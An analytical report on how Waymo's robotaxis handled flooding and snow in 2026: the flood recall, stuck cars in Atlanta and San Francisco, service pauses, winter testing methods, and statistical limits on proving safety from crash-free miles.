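Waymo restricted its operations on the day of the accident. Its Safety Board decided on a recall four days later, and the company filed the report in early May. Recall 26E026 covers 3,791 vehicles with Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems, apparently all of its cars that could drive without a human. These cars shared the same driving behaviour, and Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect.

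Waymo's own report describes a car that may slow but not stop after detecting a lane that may be impassable. By that account, the problem was the car's response. NHTSA's public summary omits the detection. *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), the agency's letter to Waymo dated 11 May, describes a car that may "slow and then drive into standing water", which a reader could take to mean that the car hadn't recognised the water.

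As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to exclude more conditions in which a car might meet a flooded, higher-speed road. This changed what its report calls the "approved scope of operation", in effect narrowing the operational design domain (ODD), but didn't address how the cars respond to flooded roads. According to Transport Topics' *Waymo Issues Robotaxi Recall After San Antonio Flood Incident*, the company said the constraints limit access to faster roads where flash flooding might occur.

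Waymo hasn't explained exactly how the two changes work together. A map can mark a road that dips through a creek bed, and a weather control can close that road when heavy rain is likely. The car avoids the road only if the map marks it and the control takes effect in time. In the formula, the two changes lower $h$, the chance of meeting a flood, but don't change $r$, the chance of responding correctly. A car that met deep water on a fast road that was still open could presumably repeat what happened in San Antonio.

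Weather controls also can't predict floods with other causes, such as a burst water main. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution asked Waymo how a car would respond to that kind of flooding, and the company didn't answer.

Restricting operations first was still sensible. Waymo could apply the restrictions to every car within hours, whereas a change in driving behaviour needs testing, because software that stops more readily for floods may also stop for wet asphalt in fast traffic. It is less clear how long Waymo should rely on restrictions instead of a repair. In its letter, NHTSA noted that Waymo had not supplied a final remedy and required an amended report describing one. No such report seems to have appeared by early December, almost seven months later. Waymo may have improved the software in the meantime, since it said in May that more updates for flooded roads were coming, but it has not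 publicly tied any of them to the recall.

### Atlanta, 20 May

A month after the San Antonio accident, more than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta during a Wednesday rush hour. Quartz reports that an empty Waymo entered a flooded road and stayed there for about an hour before the company recovered it. Video showed a Waymo, possibly the same car, stalled on North Avenue with water almost up to its headlights. By then, every recalled Waymo had received the interim remedy.

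Waymo said that only this car needed recovery and that "a handful" of others were "temporarily waylaid". The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) reports that Rachael Knudsen, a videographer at the newspaper, spent two and a half hours in a Waymo on a trip that normally takes 20 minutes. The car got stuck three times.

The car first tried to pull over for safety and drove into a flooded church car park, where a customer service agent had to reverse it out. About 15 minutes later, near Morehouse College, it drove into a flooded road at normal speed, according to Knudsen, then jerked and stopped for five to ten minutes before getting out by itself. It then reached a flooded road under a bridge, where other cars were getting through more easily in the left lane. The Waymo took the right lane, where the water was deeper,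 and got stuck again. An agent reversed it out a second time.

The app estimated that roadside help would take 54 minutes, but a human Uber driver picked Knudsen up in about 20. The Waymo later drove away without a tow, so it was not the one car that needed recovery. Counting only recovered cars therefore misses some serious failures.

Knudsen's second stop looks different from the San Antonio accident. If the car really entered the water at normal speed, it probably either missed the flood or classified it as harmless. In a milder version reported by The Washington Times (2026), Knudsen told a television station that the car slowed less than expected and that the pool wasn't very deep. Establishing what the software detected would require the car's logs. The car park incident is easier to interpret, because the car ended up in water by pulling over, which is meant to make a trip safer.

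Waymo blamed the speed of the storm and told TechCrunch that the flooding came before any official alert, according to Quartz's summary of the TechCrunch report. This is a weak excuse because official alerts are only one of the signals Waymo monitors. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car* reports that the car also got stuck before any of the company's other internal triggers could take effect.

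Waymo (2022) had already pointed out that official weather stations are typically at airports and can miss conditions a short distance away. One station above Silicon Valley is at 3,553 feet, higher than most of the region's clouds. Waymo was then introducing its own weather map to fill such gaps. However, knowing where rain will collect is harder than knowing where it is falling, and in the Atlanta storm Waymo needed to know both within minutes.

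The April restrictions may also have been too narrow for Atlanta. They covered higher-speed roads, but Knudsen's car got stuck in a car park and on roads within the city. Even if the weather trigger had worked perfectly, Waymo's cars might still have been allowed to drive in some of these places. NHTSA's recall describes one dangerous response on one type of road, and the trouble in Atlanta seems to have been broader.

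### How many cities Waymo paused in May

News reports from late May give the number of cities where Waymo had stopped service as four, five or six. The counts differ mainly because Waymo stopped service in more cities over several days, and because it had already stopped service in San Antonio weeks earlier.

| City | Start of pause | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| San Antonio | Late April | A car entered floodwater |
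| Atlanta | 20 May | Cars got stuck in floodwater |
| Dallas and Houston | By 22 May | Forecast storms |
| Austin | By 22 May | Forecast storms |

News reports differ on how many cities Waymo paused service in. *Waymo robotaxis' weather challenges prompt service pause in four cities* (Alvarez, 2026) leaves out Austin, which TTNews included for a total of five. The Washington Times also counted five and described all four Texas pauses as new on Friday. But *Waymo Suspends Service in Atlanta as Robotaxis Stumped by Floods* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that service in San Antonio had been paused since late April. Semafor counted six cities on 25 May, so Waymo had probably paused service in another city over the holiday weekend.

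The new Texas pauses came before the storms. The Associated Press' *Waymo pauses driverless car service in Atlanta and Texas* reports that forecasters expected severe thunderstorms in the state on Friday and possible flash floods along the Gulf Coast on Saturday.

Waymo resumed service in Atlanta after about a week, according to Witherite Law Group's *Waymo resumes service in Atlanta after flood pause*. The law firm is critical of Waymo, and its page cites the Journal-Constitution for details of the pause. A week left little time to change how the cars respond to floods and test the result, so Waymo more likely relied on drier weather and faster triggers. In Texas, later announcements show only the latest dates by which service could have restarted. Waymo opened its Houston service to everyone on 20 August (Waymo, 2026), so cars were running there by then. San Antonio opened to everyone in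 October, though Waymo may have carried a smaller group of riders earlier.

### San Francisco in November

On 18 November, a storm flooded streets in San Francisco, where Waymo had some of its longest experience. By about 10:20 a.m., water was spouting from manhole covers on Oak Street, and the Waymo described earlier had stopped in front of it. Barmann reports that several Waymos had apparently stalled on the street. The woman who filmed one of them complained that it was blocking the shallowest of the flooded lanes. The Machine Record lists another disabled car at Bayshore Boulevard and Industrial Street. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several cars caused traffic jams because they couldn't get through flooded streets.

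At about the same time, a rider, Edward Frazer, posted a video from a Waymo that had spent an hour and a half trying to get from North Beach to Mission Bay, a few miles away. It had pulled over about ten times. Frazer could no longer reach customer support and guessed that too many people were calling. That would fit what happened during the power failure eleven months earlier, when requests overwhelmed Waymo's remote staff.

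Waymo announced the pause in the app shortly after 11 a.m. Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026), an unsigned local report, gives the affected area as San Francisco, the Peninsula and the South Bay. Waymo's notice said the service would return "when road conditions improve and the forecast is clear." The company kept the service closed for the rest of the day.

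California banned Waymo's cars from freeways the day before the storm (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026), but the ban had nothing to do with flooding. Waymo had earlier recalled its software over problems in construction zones, and its cars were due back on Bay Area freeways at the end of July, according to Barmann's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026). The new ban could have made the flood problem slightly worse by keeping cars on city streets, but there is no evidence that it affected any of the cars that got stuck.

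Waymo must have restarted within days, because on Sunday 22 November it announced a pause starting the next morning. The mayor said Waymo had agreed to this advance pause. ABC News reported that the king tides would peak on Tuesday and Wednesday, with coastal flooding expected through at least Thursday, Thanksgiving Day.

The pause had no announced end date, according to *Monday Morning Headlines* (Barmann, 2026). No public report seems to give the date service resumed, so the number of rides lost is also unknown.

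### Detection, response and prediction

The table sorts the best-described events by what seems to have gone wrong. The Atlanta entries are partly inference, because Waymo has not published a technical account of either car's behaviour.

| Event | Detecting water | Choosing a response | Predicting the flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Antonio, empty car | Worked | Failed | Failed |
| Atlanta, empty car | Unclear | Unclear | Failed |
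| Atlanta, Knudsen's ride | Probably failed at least once | Failed in the car park and probably under the bridge | Failed |
| San Francisco, Oak Street | Apparently worked | Avoided deep water but blocked traffic | Failed for this street |
| San Francisco, Frazer's ride | Apparently worked repeatedly | Avoided floods but couldn't finish the trip | Failed for this route |

The empty car that drove into the water in Atlanta must have failed either to detect the water or to respond correctly, but it isn't clear which from the public accounts. The cause of the failure on the bridge is also unclear. The car may have detected water in both lanes but been unable to tell that it was deeper in the right lane, because depth is hard to measure with any of its sensors. It could perhaps have inferred this from the cars on the left, which were getting through more easily.

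The stop on Oak Street isn't good evidence that Waymo had repaired the recalled defect, though it looks like progress after San Antonio, where the car drove on. The defect affects higher-speed roads, and Oak Street is a city street, so the software might have stopped the car there in April too. A fair test would require a Waymo to meet deep water on a fast road, which the interim restrictions are supposed to prevent. Effective restrictions therefore reduce the evidence Waymo can get from ordinary service about whether the car would respond correctly.

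Stopping was also only part of the right response on Oak Street. A human driver might have reversed, turned round or edged through the shallow lane. The Waymo would have needed to compare the depth of the lanes, or to recognise that the cars behind needed the lane it was blocking. Frazer's car pulled over ten times. Each stop may likewise have been reasonable, but the trip failed because the car kept meeting new floods. A human dispatcher with a map of the flooding might have ended the trip much earlier.

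Prediction failed in all three cities, though to different degrees. In San Francisco, Waymo said it had followed the storm for hours and reduced its fleet, so it expected bad weather, but it didn't predict flooding on some of the streets its cars were using. Part of the Mission District around Harrison Street, where the water reportedly reached about three feet, is notorious for flooding, so Waymo could mark it permanently on its maps. Flooding on Oak Street was harder to predict because the water came up through manholes. San Francisco's storm drains share pipes with its sewers, and the system overflowed in several places that day. Even an accurate rain forecast wouldn't have identified those manholes without a model of the pipes beneath them.

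### Were the pauses prudent or late?

Waymo paused three Texas services before the May storms and its Bay Area service before Thanksgiving week, in both cases before its cars got into trouble. The San Antonio car was empty, and the reports from Atlanta and San Francisco describe frustrated passengers and blocked traffic but no injuries to Waymo riders. Human drivers also got stuck. On the morning of 18 November, San Francisco firefighters rescued two people from cars in floodwater at Alemany and Bayshore boulevards.

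That comparison shows little about whether Waymos or human drivers did worse. Far more human drivers than Waymos use San Francisco's streets, and the count of two rescues excludes anyone who got stuck but didn't need firefighters. A fair comparison would require knowing how many cars of each kind encountered flooding, and nobody has published those numbers.

Waymo paused service in Atlanta and, on 18 November, in San Francisco only after cars had got stuck. The case that it acted too late is stronger for San Francisco. In Atlanta, heavy rain caused flooding before any alert, and pausing for every possible thunderstorm would stop service on many summer afternoons. Whether Waymo should have paused earlier there depends on that day's forecast. In San Francisco, it had hours of notice. Frazer's trip had begun by about 8:50 a.m., more than two hours before the pause, and the car on Oak Street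 was blocking traffic about 40 minutes before it. An operator could use repeated stops by one car as direct evidence for closing streets or recalling the fleet.

Waymo might argue, with some justification, that it had already reduced the fleet and that an immediate pause would have left riders looking for another way home in a storm. But a smaller fleet helps only if staff can still look after it, and at least one passenger couldn't reach them.

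The advance pauses also came soon after failures. Waymo paused service in Texas within two days of the Atlanta flood, and again in the Bay Area five days after the Oak Street jam. Storms often arrive in runs, so the timing may be a coincidence. Waymo may also have become more cautious because the failures embarrassed it or because city officials pressed it. An operator with a fixed rule would pause as readily for the season's first dangerous storm as for its second. Waymo hasn't published its rule, and three episodes are too few to infer one.

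The advance pauses seem prudent given what the cars had just done, but the pause on 18 November seems to have come late. Waymo would need to pause less often if its cars could reliably stop before deep water and move out of other people's way. Until it publishes a final remedy for the recall, outsiders have little basis for judging how close the cars are to doing that on a fast road.

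## How a driving system is tested for rain and snow

Waymo can't choose when a fast road floods, so it may wait a long time to learn how its cars now respond to deep water there. Snow is easier to find because its engineers can drive to the mountains whenever a storm is due. Waymo (2017) reports that it has tested in cold weather since 2012, but its first public service in a snowy city opened only in September 2026. This is probably in part because a few winters of test driving will expose common faults but provide little evidence about rare, fatal ones.

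Companies usually add a new kind of weather to an operational design domain (ODD) in stages. Engineers record data in that weather, test cars on closed tracks and in weather chambers, and run simulations. The cars then drive themselves on public roads, first with a safety driver, then with nobody at the wheel, and finally with passengers. The stages overlap. In its October 2025 account of its winter programme, Waymo describes road driving, track tests and simulation as parts of a single validation step and doesn't give a pass mark for any of them.

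### Recordings, tracks, chambers and simulation

Snow often makes up less than 5% of Waymo's driving data, and rarer conditions only a fraction of a percent, according to *Is Waymo ready for winter?* Waymo therefore sends cars to places with reliable snow, such as Upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada. Recordings from these trips include real snowbanks and real drivers losing grip, but if a person was steering, they can't show how the system would cope with its own mistakes. The snow may also differ from the snow where the cars will operate. It may stay cold and dry for weeks, for example, while snow in Denver often melts in the afternoon sun and refreezes overnight.

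On a closed track, engineers can freeze a stretch of road, measure its friction and send the car over it again and again. Waymo uses tracks for extreme cases such as losing traction on ice. This is the best way to find out whether the car can brake and steer on a surface of known friction, but the number of trials is small. Thirty good stops in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10%. The engineers also know where the ice is, so the test doesn't measure how often a car would meet ice in a city. Recognising it is a separate problem. Frances Zhu, who studies autonomous systems at the Colorado School of Mines, describes black ice as "nearly invisible even to advanced sensors" in Westword's *Will Denver's Snowless Winter Affect Waymo's Rollout?*

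Waymo has also put a car in a snow chamber. A chamber lets engineers repeat the same snowfall at different temperatures and check whether heaters and wipers keep the sensors clear, but they have to account for the car's speed. Suppose snow equivalent to 2 mm of water per hour falls at 1 metre per second. On a car driving at 15 metres per second (34 mph), a forward-facing sensor window would collect snow 15 times as fast as a flat roof of the same area. If every flake stuck, a heater would need about 28 watts just to melt the snow on a window of 100 square centimetres. Air carries some flakes around the window, but a parked car under gently falling snow would still be much too easy a test.

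Simulation can continue through the summer and include events that test drivers are unlikely to meet. Waymo gives the example of the snow that fell on New Orleans in early 2025, which it calls a once-in-100-year event. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains how the company used simulation to help decide whether software was ready for a given ODD. Engineers listed specific dangerous situations for that ODD, ran the new software through each one, and added up the collisions and serious injuries. They compared the results with a model of an attentive, unimpaired human driver. They also listed how the ODD differed from earlier ones and which situations were new.

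For snow, the new situations might include a car sliding through a red light, or a pedestrian walking in the road because snow has buried the pavement. The model of the human driver would also need to change, because even an attentive driver takes longer to stop on snow. The 2022 paper applies the method to San Francisco and Phoenix, so it doesn't show how Waymo handles either problem.

### Driving with and without a safety driver

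Jake Tretter, a Waymo programme manager near Detroit, told Schwab (2025, *Q&A*) that the company opens a new city in stages. Cars first map the city. Employees then drive manually to collect data, and later sit behind the wheel while the system drives. After that the cars go driverless, and eventually they take passengers. Tretter said Miami and Dallas would be quicker to open than northern cities, where Waymo had to validate its cars in snow and ice.

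A safety driver lets engineers test the system in real traffic without relying on it completely. But each time the driver takes over, nobody finds out what the car would have done next. Suppose drivers take over 40 times in 20,000 snowy miles. If one takeover in 40 prevented a crash, the system alone would have crashed about once every 20,000 miles; if only one in 400 did, about once every 200,000 miles. Engineers can simulate what would have followed each takeover, but the estimated crash rate then depends on how accurate the simulation is.

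A count of snowy miles also mixes easy driving with hard driving. A thousand miles on ploughed streets would be little evidence of how a car handles a side street with deep ruts. In March 2026 Waymo released videos of its cars driving in snow in several cities. PhillyVoice reports that the Philadelphia car drove on a freshly ploughed street with a light dusting of snow, while the cars in New York, Denver and Detroit faced tougher conditions.

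Driverless tests without passengers can reveal problems that a safety driver can hide. The car has to find its own stopping place, remote staff have to work out what went wrong, and a recovery crew may have to reach the car through the same snow. These tests still expose other road users to the car's mistakes, and a small test fleet can't show what would happen if hundreds of cars got stuck at once.

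A robotaxi also has to stop where passengers can reach the door. Even if it drives well in snow, a snowbank could keep a wheelchair user from reaching it. Sandy Karp, a Waymo spokesperson, told Westword that the company was still working on pick-up points around snowbanks, charging in freezing temperatures, and fitting its operations around road maintenance and closures.

Testing continues after launch. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) says that the company monitors whether its cars meet the measures it based its approval on. A large fleet produces useful results on ordinary city driving within weeks, but the company may have to wait until the next winter for results on snow.

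### Denver's first winter

Waymo began testing in Denver in September 2025 and planned to open its service there early in 2026. The city was supposed to be a good place to practise driving in winter weather, but Westword reports that it had its hottest, driest winter in nearly a century, so the cars encountered little snow or ice.

Waymo replied that this didn't matter much, because every car benefits from what the others learn. *Despite not-so-snowy winter, Waymo still steering toward 2026 Denver rollout* (Fish, 2026) quotes the company's examples of snowstorms in Minneapolis and freezing temperatures in Florida. The argument is reasonable for the software, since a detector that learns to recognise a snow-covered car in Minneapolis should recognise one in Denver. It is weaker for things that differ between cities, such as how quickly crews plough the side streets. Waymo seems to accept this,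 because it told PhillyVoice that it was learning "how each city responds to snow".

On 8 July 2026 Waymo announced that its cars would soon drive in Denver without a safety driver, at first carrying only employees. Chuang (2026), in *Waymo cars will land in Denver "soon"*, reported in late August that dozens of cars had been carrying employees for more than a month and were often empty. Public rides began on 1 September. None of these cars can have driven through snow in Denver without a safety driver before then, because it doesn't snow there in July or August.

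Waymo started its Denver service small, with dozens of cars covering 60 square miles and riders invited gradually from a list of tens of thousands (Prentzel, 2026, *Waymo will offer public rides in Denver starting Tuesday*). The cars are Ojais, a new electric model with the sixth-generation driving system, which has extra sensor cleaning for snow. According to Waymo (2026), the Ojai first carried passengers in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. Starting in those cities was a sensible way to find faults in a new vehicle, but it couldn't test the winter equipment.

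In a typical year Denver gets around 56 inches of snow, while Nashville, previously the coldest city with a Waymo service, gets less than five, according to TNW's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa*. (The 30-year average at Denver's airport is lower, at 47 inches.) TNW reports that Waymo didn't say whether its cars would drive in snow, and Waymo's launch announcement, *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026), doesn't mention snow. Waymo said in 2025 that it would expand with "clear guidelines about when our vehicles will operate based on local conditions", but it doesn't seem to have published any for Denver.

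On 14 October Waymo opened its San Diego and Tampa services to anyone with the app, but not its Denver service, which had launched on the same day as those two. Waymo may have wanted to keep the Denver service small until it had operated in some snow, or may have had too few cars there. As of early December, there seemed to be no public report of Waymo carrying passengers through snow in Denver or pausing the service because of it.

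### Detroit, and Tesla's different approach

*Driverless cars hit the streets of downtown Detroit* (Kast and Grainer, 2026) reported that Waymo started driverless testing there in October 2026. This order is better than Denver's for learning about snow, because if Waymo keeps the cars running through the winter, they can drive empty in snow before they carry the public. If Waymo parks them during storms or puts safety drivers back in, the winter would provide much less evidence.

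Henry Liu, who directs the University of Michigan's Mcity test centre, told Axios that the state's rules for automated vehicles are "very permissive". Waymo therefore has to decide largely for itself when its cars are ready for a Michigan winter.

WJR's *Tesla Cybercabs Join Waymo in Detroit's Robotaxi Race* (2026) reported in early November that Tesla had started testing its Cybercabs on roads around Detroit. The cars have only cameras, so they have fewer alternatives when snow fills the air or covers a window. WJR describes the coming winter as a test for both Tesla and Waymo.

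Tesla probably has far more supervised driving in snow than Waymo does, because its customers use Full Self-Driving in northern states and Canada. This driving helps with training and with finding common faults. But customers choose when to switch the system on, and many presumably switch it off when the road looks bad, so the record overrepresents easier snow. Human drivers can also step in to prevent crashes. The production Cybercab has no steering wheel, so Tesla has to do the safety-driver stage in other cars or in specially equipped Cybercabs. Tesla doesn't appear to have published a winter testing method comparable to Waymo's, which itself gives few figures.

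### The rule of three

A clean record is better evidence when it covers more miles, and there is a simple way to calculate how much better. If crashes of some kind happen independently at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per mile, the chance of seeing none in $n$ miles is $e^{-\lambda n}$. The highest rate that still has a 5% chance of producing a clean record satisfies

$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

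This is the *rule of three*. After $n$ miles with no event, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about $3/n$.

American drivers are involved in roughly 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated that a company would need 275 million miles without a death to show that its robotaxis have a lower rate. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. They concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving alone before releasing their cars.

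Those miles cover all weather. If rain makes up 5% of driving, the company has to drive about 5.4 billion miles in total to get 270 million in the rain. The table applies the same calculation to less serious events, using approximate US rates for human drivers in all weather. It also includes a condition that makes up 1% of driving, as snow might in some cities.

| Event | Human rate | Clean miles needed in one condition | Total miles if it is 5% of driving | Total miles if it is 1% of driving |
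|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.1 per 100 million miles | 270 million | 5.4 billion | 27 billion |
| Crash with an injury | 0.5 per million miles | 6 million | 120 million | 600 million |
| Any crash reported to police | 2 per million miles | 1.5 million | 30 million | 150 million |

In October 2025 Waymo reported "tens of thousands of miles" in snow. If that meant 50,000 miles without a crash, which Waymo hasn't said, the upper limit on the crash rate would be about one every 17,000 miles. That is about 30 times human drivers' rate of police-reported crashes. For deaths, the limit would be more than 5,000 times the human rate. Counting crashes over 50,000 miles can't rule out rates this high, but that isn't evidence that the cars are anywhere near that dangerous.

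Even this calculation is generous to the driving system, because people were probably behind the wheel for most of those miles and would deserve some of the credit for a clean record. The miles also accumulated over years, with different sensors and software. The rule strictly applies only to a system that doesn't change, so a company that wants to count old miles must argue that its new version is at least as safe in snow as the old one.

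California requires 25,000 extra test miles before a company can drop a weather restriction, which is a similarly small sample. Even if a company drove all of them in the newly permitted weather without a crash, the upper limit on its crash rate would be one crash every 8,300 miles.

Waymo says its safety analysis covered more than 270 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026, about the distance in the first row of the table. However, the rule applies only if nobody died in those miles, and they were driven in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco, where snow is rare or absent. If 5% of the miles were in rain, that would be about 13.5 million miles. With no deaths in those miles, the upper limit on the death rate in rain would be about 20 times the human rate.

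The test is also hard to pass, even for a very safe car. A fleet with one fifth the death rate of human drivers would still have a 45% chance of at least one death in 270 million miles. After one death, the company would need about 430 million miles to establish the same limit. A single fatal crash in the rain, or a clean record over a few thousand miles, is therefore weak evidence of how a system compares with human drivers.

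### Making do with fewer miles

No company will drive 27 billion miles before it carries passengers in snow, so its safety case has to combine other kinds of evidence. The main claim might be that the cars can carry passengers on roads with up to 3 cm of snow without unreasonable risk. Supporting claims would be that the car recognises deeper snow, keeps its sensors clear, can stop within the distance it can sense, and can reach a safe place when it can't continue. Chamber tests support the claim about sensors and track tests support the one about stopping, so the company doesn't need crash data for every claim.

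This works only if the list is complete and the protections don't fail together. Suppose a crash requires three protections to fail, and each fails in one storm out of 100. If the failures are independent, all three fail in one storm out of a million. But heavy, wet snow can cover the sensors, reduce grip and bury the kerb where the car would stop. If the same snow causes all three failures, they could happen together in one storm out of 100.

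#### Counting less severe events

Minor crashes are more common than deaths, so a company can measure them sooner. At the rates in the table, human drivers have about one death for every 180 crashes reported to police. If a robotaxi's crashes in snow had the same mix of severities, about 1.5 million crash-free miles would also support a claim about deaths.

A robotaxi's mix of minor and serious crashes may well differ from a human driver's. Many human crashes in snow are slow slides into a kerb or another car. A robotaxi might avoid nearly all of these by driving gently, but still fail to detect a pedestrian in a white coat and hit them without braking. It would then have few crashes, but a large share of them would be serious. Takeovers and hard braking are more common than crashes and can reveal problems within days, but a company that uses them to predict deaths has to assume even more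 ratios between minor events and serious ones.

#### Counting simulated events

Simulation helps most when engineers can separate how often a dangerous situation arises from what the car does in it. The crash rate per mile is

$$\lambda = \sum_i e_i c_i$$

where $e_i$ is how often situation $i$ arises per mile, and $c_i$ is the chance that it ends in a crash. Suppose that another car slides into the robotaxi's path once every 1,000 snowy miles, and the company wants to show that this causes less than one crash in 10 million miles. The chance of a crash each time must then be below 1 in 10,000. By the rule of three, this takes 30,000 simulated slides with no crash, which computers can run quickly. On the road it would take 30 million snowy miles.

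The saving depends on the simulation being accurate. If the true chance of a crash exceeds the simulated one by at most $\delta$, then after $N$ runs with no crash, the upper limit on the true chance is

$$c \le \frac{3}{N} + \delta$$

More runs reduce the first term but don't affect $\delta$. If the simulated tyres grip slightly too well and $\delta$ is 0.001, the limit after 30,000 runs is 0.0011, and a million more runs would barely lower it. To confirm directly that the true chance is as low as 0.001, engineers would need about 3,000 crash-free trials on real snow. The sum also leaves out any situation nobody thought to include, a weakness it shares with lists of ODD conditions.

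#### Borrowing evidence from clear weather

Much of what a robotaxi does in snow, such as obeying a stop sign, is the same as on a dry day. It would be wasteful to ignore 270 million miles of experience with that. One way to include it is to count each clear mile as a fraction $w$ of a snowy one:

$$n_{\text{effective}} = n_{\text{snow}} + w\,n_{\text{clear}}$$

If $w$ is 1%, the 270 million miles add the equivalent of 2.7 million snowy miles, 54 times the 50,000 in the earlier example. The result then depends almost entirely on the choice of $w$, which nobody seems to have measured. It should probably vary by task, because miles in clear weather are good evidence of how the car behaves at a stop sign but poor evidence of how well it detects objects in heavy snow, where L4DR lost 23 points even after training on such weather.

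#### Choosing the human benchmark

The distance required also depends on which human drivers the company compares its cars with. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds that the EU's regulation on automated driving uses human performance as the baseline and ties the criteria to the system's ODD. UN Regulation 157 also uses a human baseline but doesn't tie it to a specific ODD. If people die twice as often per mile in snow as on average, comparing the cars with human drivers in snow would halve the required distance to about 135 million miles. That comparison is fair for passengers who would travel in the snow anyway, but less fair for those who would stay at home if they couldn't get a robotaxi.

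Waymo may have to agree with German regulators on the weather in which its cars may drive, because under EU rules this is part of what the authorities approve. TNW reports that Waymo planned to start mapping Munich in autumn 2026 and wants a service there by late 2027.

#### Starting small

A company can also limit the harm from being wrong by starting with a small fleet in light snow and adding cars slowly. Suppose 50 cars in Denver each drive 100 miles a day on 20 snowy days a winter, for a total of 100,000 miles. Even if they were ten times as deadly as human drivers, the chance of a death that winter would be only about 1 in 90. But a winter without a death would be almost equally likely if the cars were a tenth as deadly as human drivers, so it would be little evidence of safety. With 50 cars, Waymo would need 15 such winters without a reported crash to reach the 1.5 million miles in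 the table's last row, while 1,000 cars could drive that far in one winter.

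## What crash and service records show about bad weather

Waymo's cars have driven far more in rain than in snow, probably enough to estimate how often they injure someone in rain, but the company doesn't publish that rate. Its public safety figures combine all the weather its cars drove in, so they don't cover conditions in which Waymo took the cars off the road.

### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo's safety page covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, 64% of them in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. The human benchmark comes from police crash records and traffic estimates for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo weights the benchmark towards the neighbourhoods where its own cars drive most. For injury crashes, it also raises the human rate to account for the roughly 32% not reported to police.

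| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |

The intervals are calculated from the number of Waymo crashes used for each row (about 3, 183 and 80), treating the human rate as exact. Chance therefore explains the difference very poorly, even for serious injuries.

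In peer-reviewed work covering Waymo's first 56.7 million miles, the company's researchers report 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than with human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) summarises a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had nine property-damage claims and two bodily-injury claims, which were 88% and 92% below the rates for human drivers.

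The best independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read company descriptions of crashes from 2021 to 2024 and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes in almost 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with an interval of about 60% to 76% if calculated the same way as the intervals in the table.

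Safety estimates depend heavily on the choice of benchmark. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a reduction in crashes of only 35% in San Francisco, where Waymo calculates a 90% reduction in injury crashes. The two figures cover different crashes, which probably explains much of the gap. Location may explain some of the rest. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, cites research on a robotaxi fleet that moved into busier parts of San Francisco after its commercial launch. Human crash rates where it then drove were over 30% above the county average.

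If location can shift a benchmark by 30%, weather might shift it too. Waymo breaks its results down by city, outcome and type of crash, but not by weather, and nobody else seems to have published a separate rate for rain or fog. Waymo argues that comparing its crashes with human crashes in the same places implicitly accounts for many driving conditions. This is reasonable for ordinary rain in Atlanta, which both Waymo's cars and human drivers encounter, but not for hours when Waymo's cars are parked and people are still driving. Waymo also says that neither side of the comparison includes appreciable snow, so the figures can't show how its cars will perform in Denver's snow.

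The outcomes in the table also exclude most of what went wrong in the floods. The figures cover Atlanta in May, when the storm of 20 May hit, but news reports of the storm mention no injuries or airbag deployments, so the cars that got stuck that day probably weren't counted in any row.

### What the federal reports leave out

Companies must report certain robotaxi crashes to NHTSA under its Standing General Order. The public file has columns for clear, cloudy, rain, snow, fog or smoke, and severe wind, and another for the road surface. California's crash data lacked formal weather fields until 2018, according to *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (2025). An outsider can now count the reported crashes that happened in rain, but can't calculate a crash rate from that count.

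The federal crash file can't show whether robotaxis crash more often per mile in rain, because companies don't have to report how far their fleets drive. Suppose a company reports 10 crashes in rain and 90 in dry weather. If it drove 10% of its miles in rain, its cars crashed equally often per mile in both. If it drove only 2% of its miles in rain, they crashed more than five times as often per mile in rain. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025) defines the file's mileage column as the odometer reading of the car that crashed, not the fleet's mileage. NHTSA also warns that it has not adjusted the crash counts for distance or for operational design domain (ODD). Waymo voluntarily reports its driverless mileage but its rivals don't, so IIHS has asked NHTSA to require standardised mileage reports from every company.

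Tows in the reports may also be a poor guide to damage in a storm. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, assembled 2,450 distinct crashes from the federal files and found 791 in which only the automated vehicle needed a tow, against 159 in which the other vehicle did. Jang attributes the gap to companies towing any car that can't resume driving itself, however light the damage. A car towed after a flood could therefore be ruined or just have a wet sensor.

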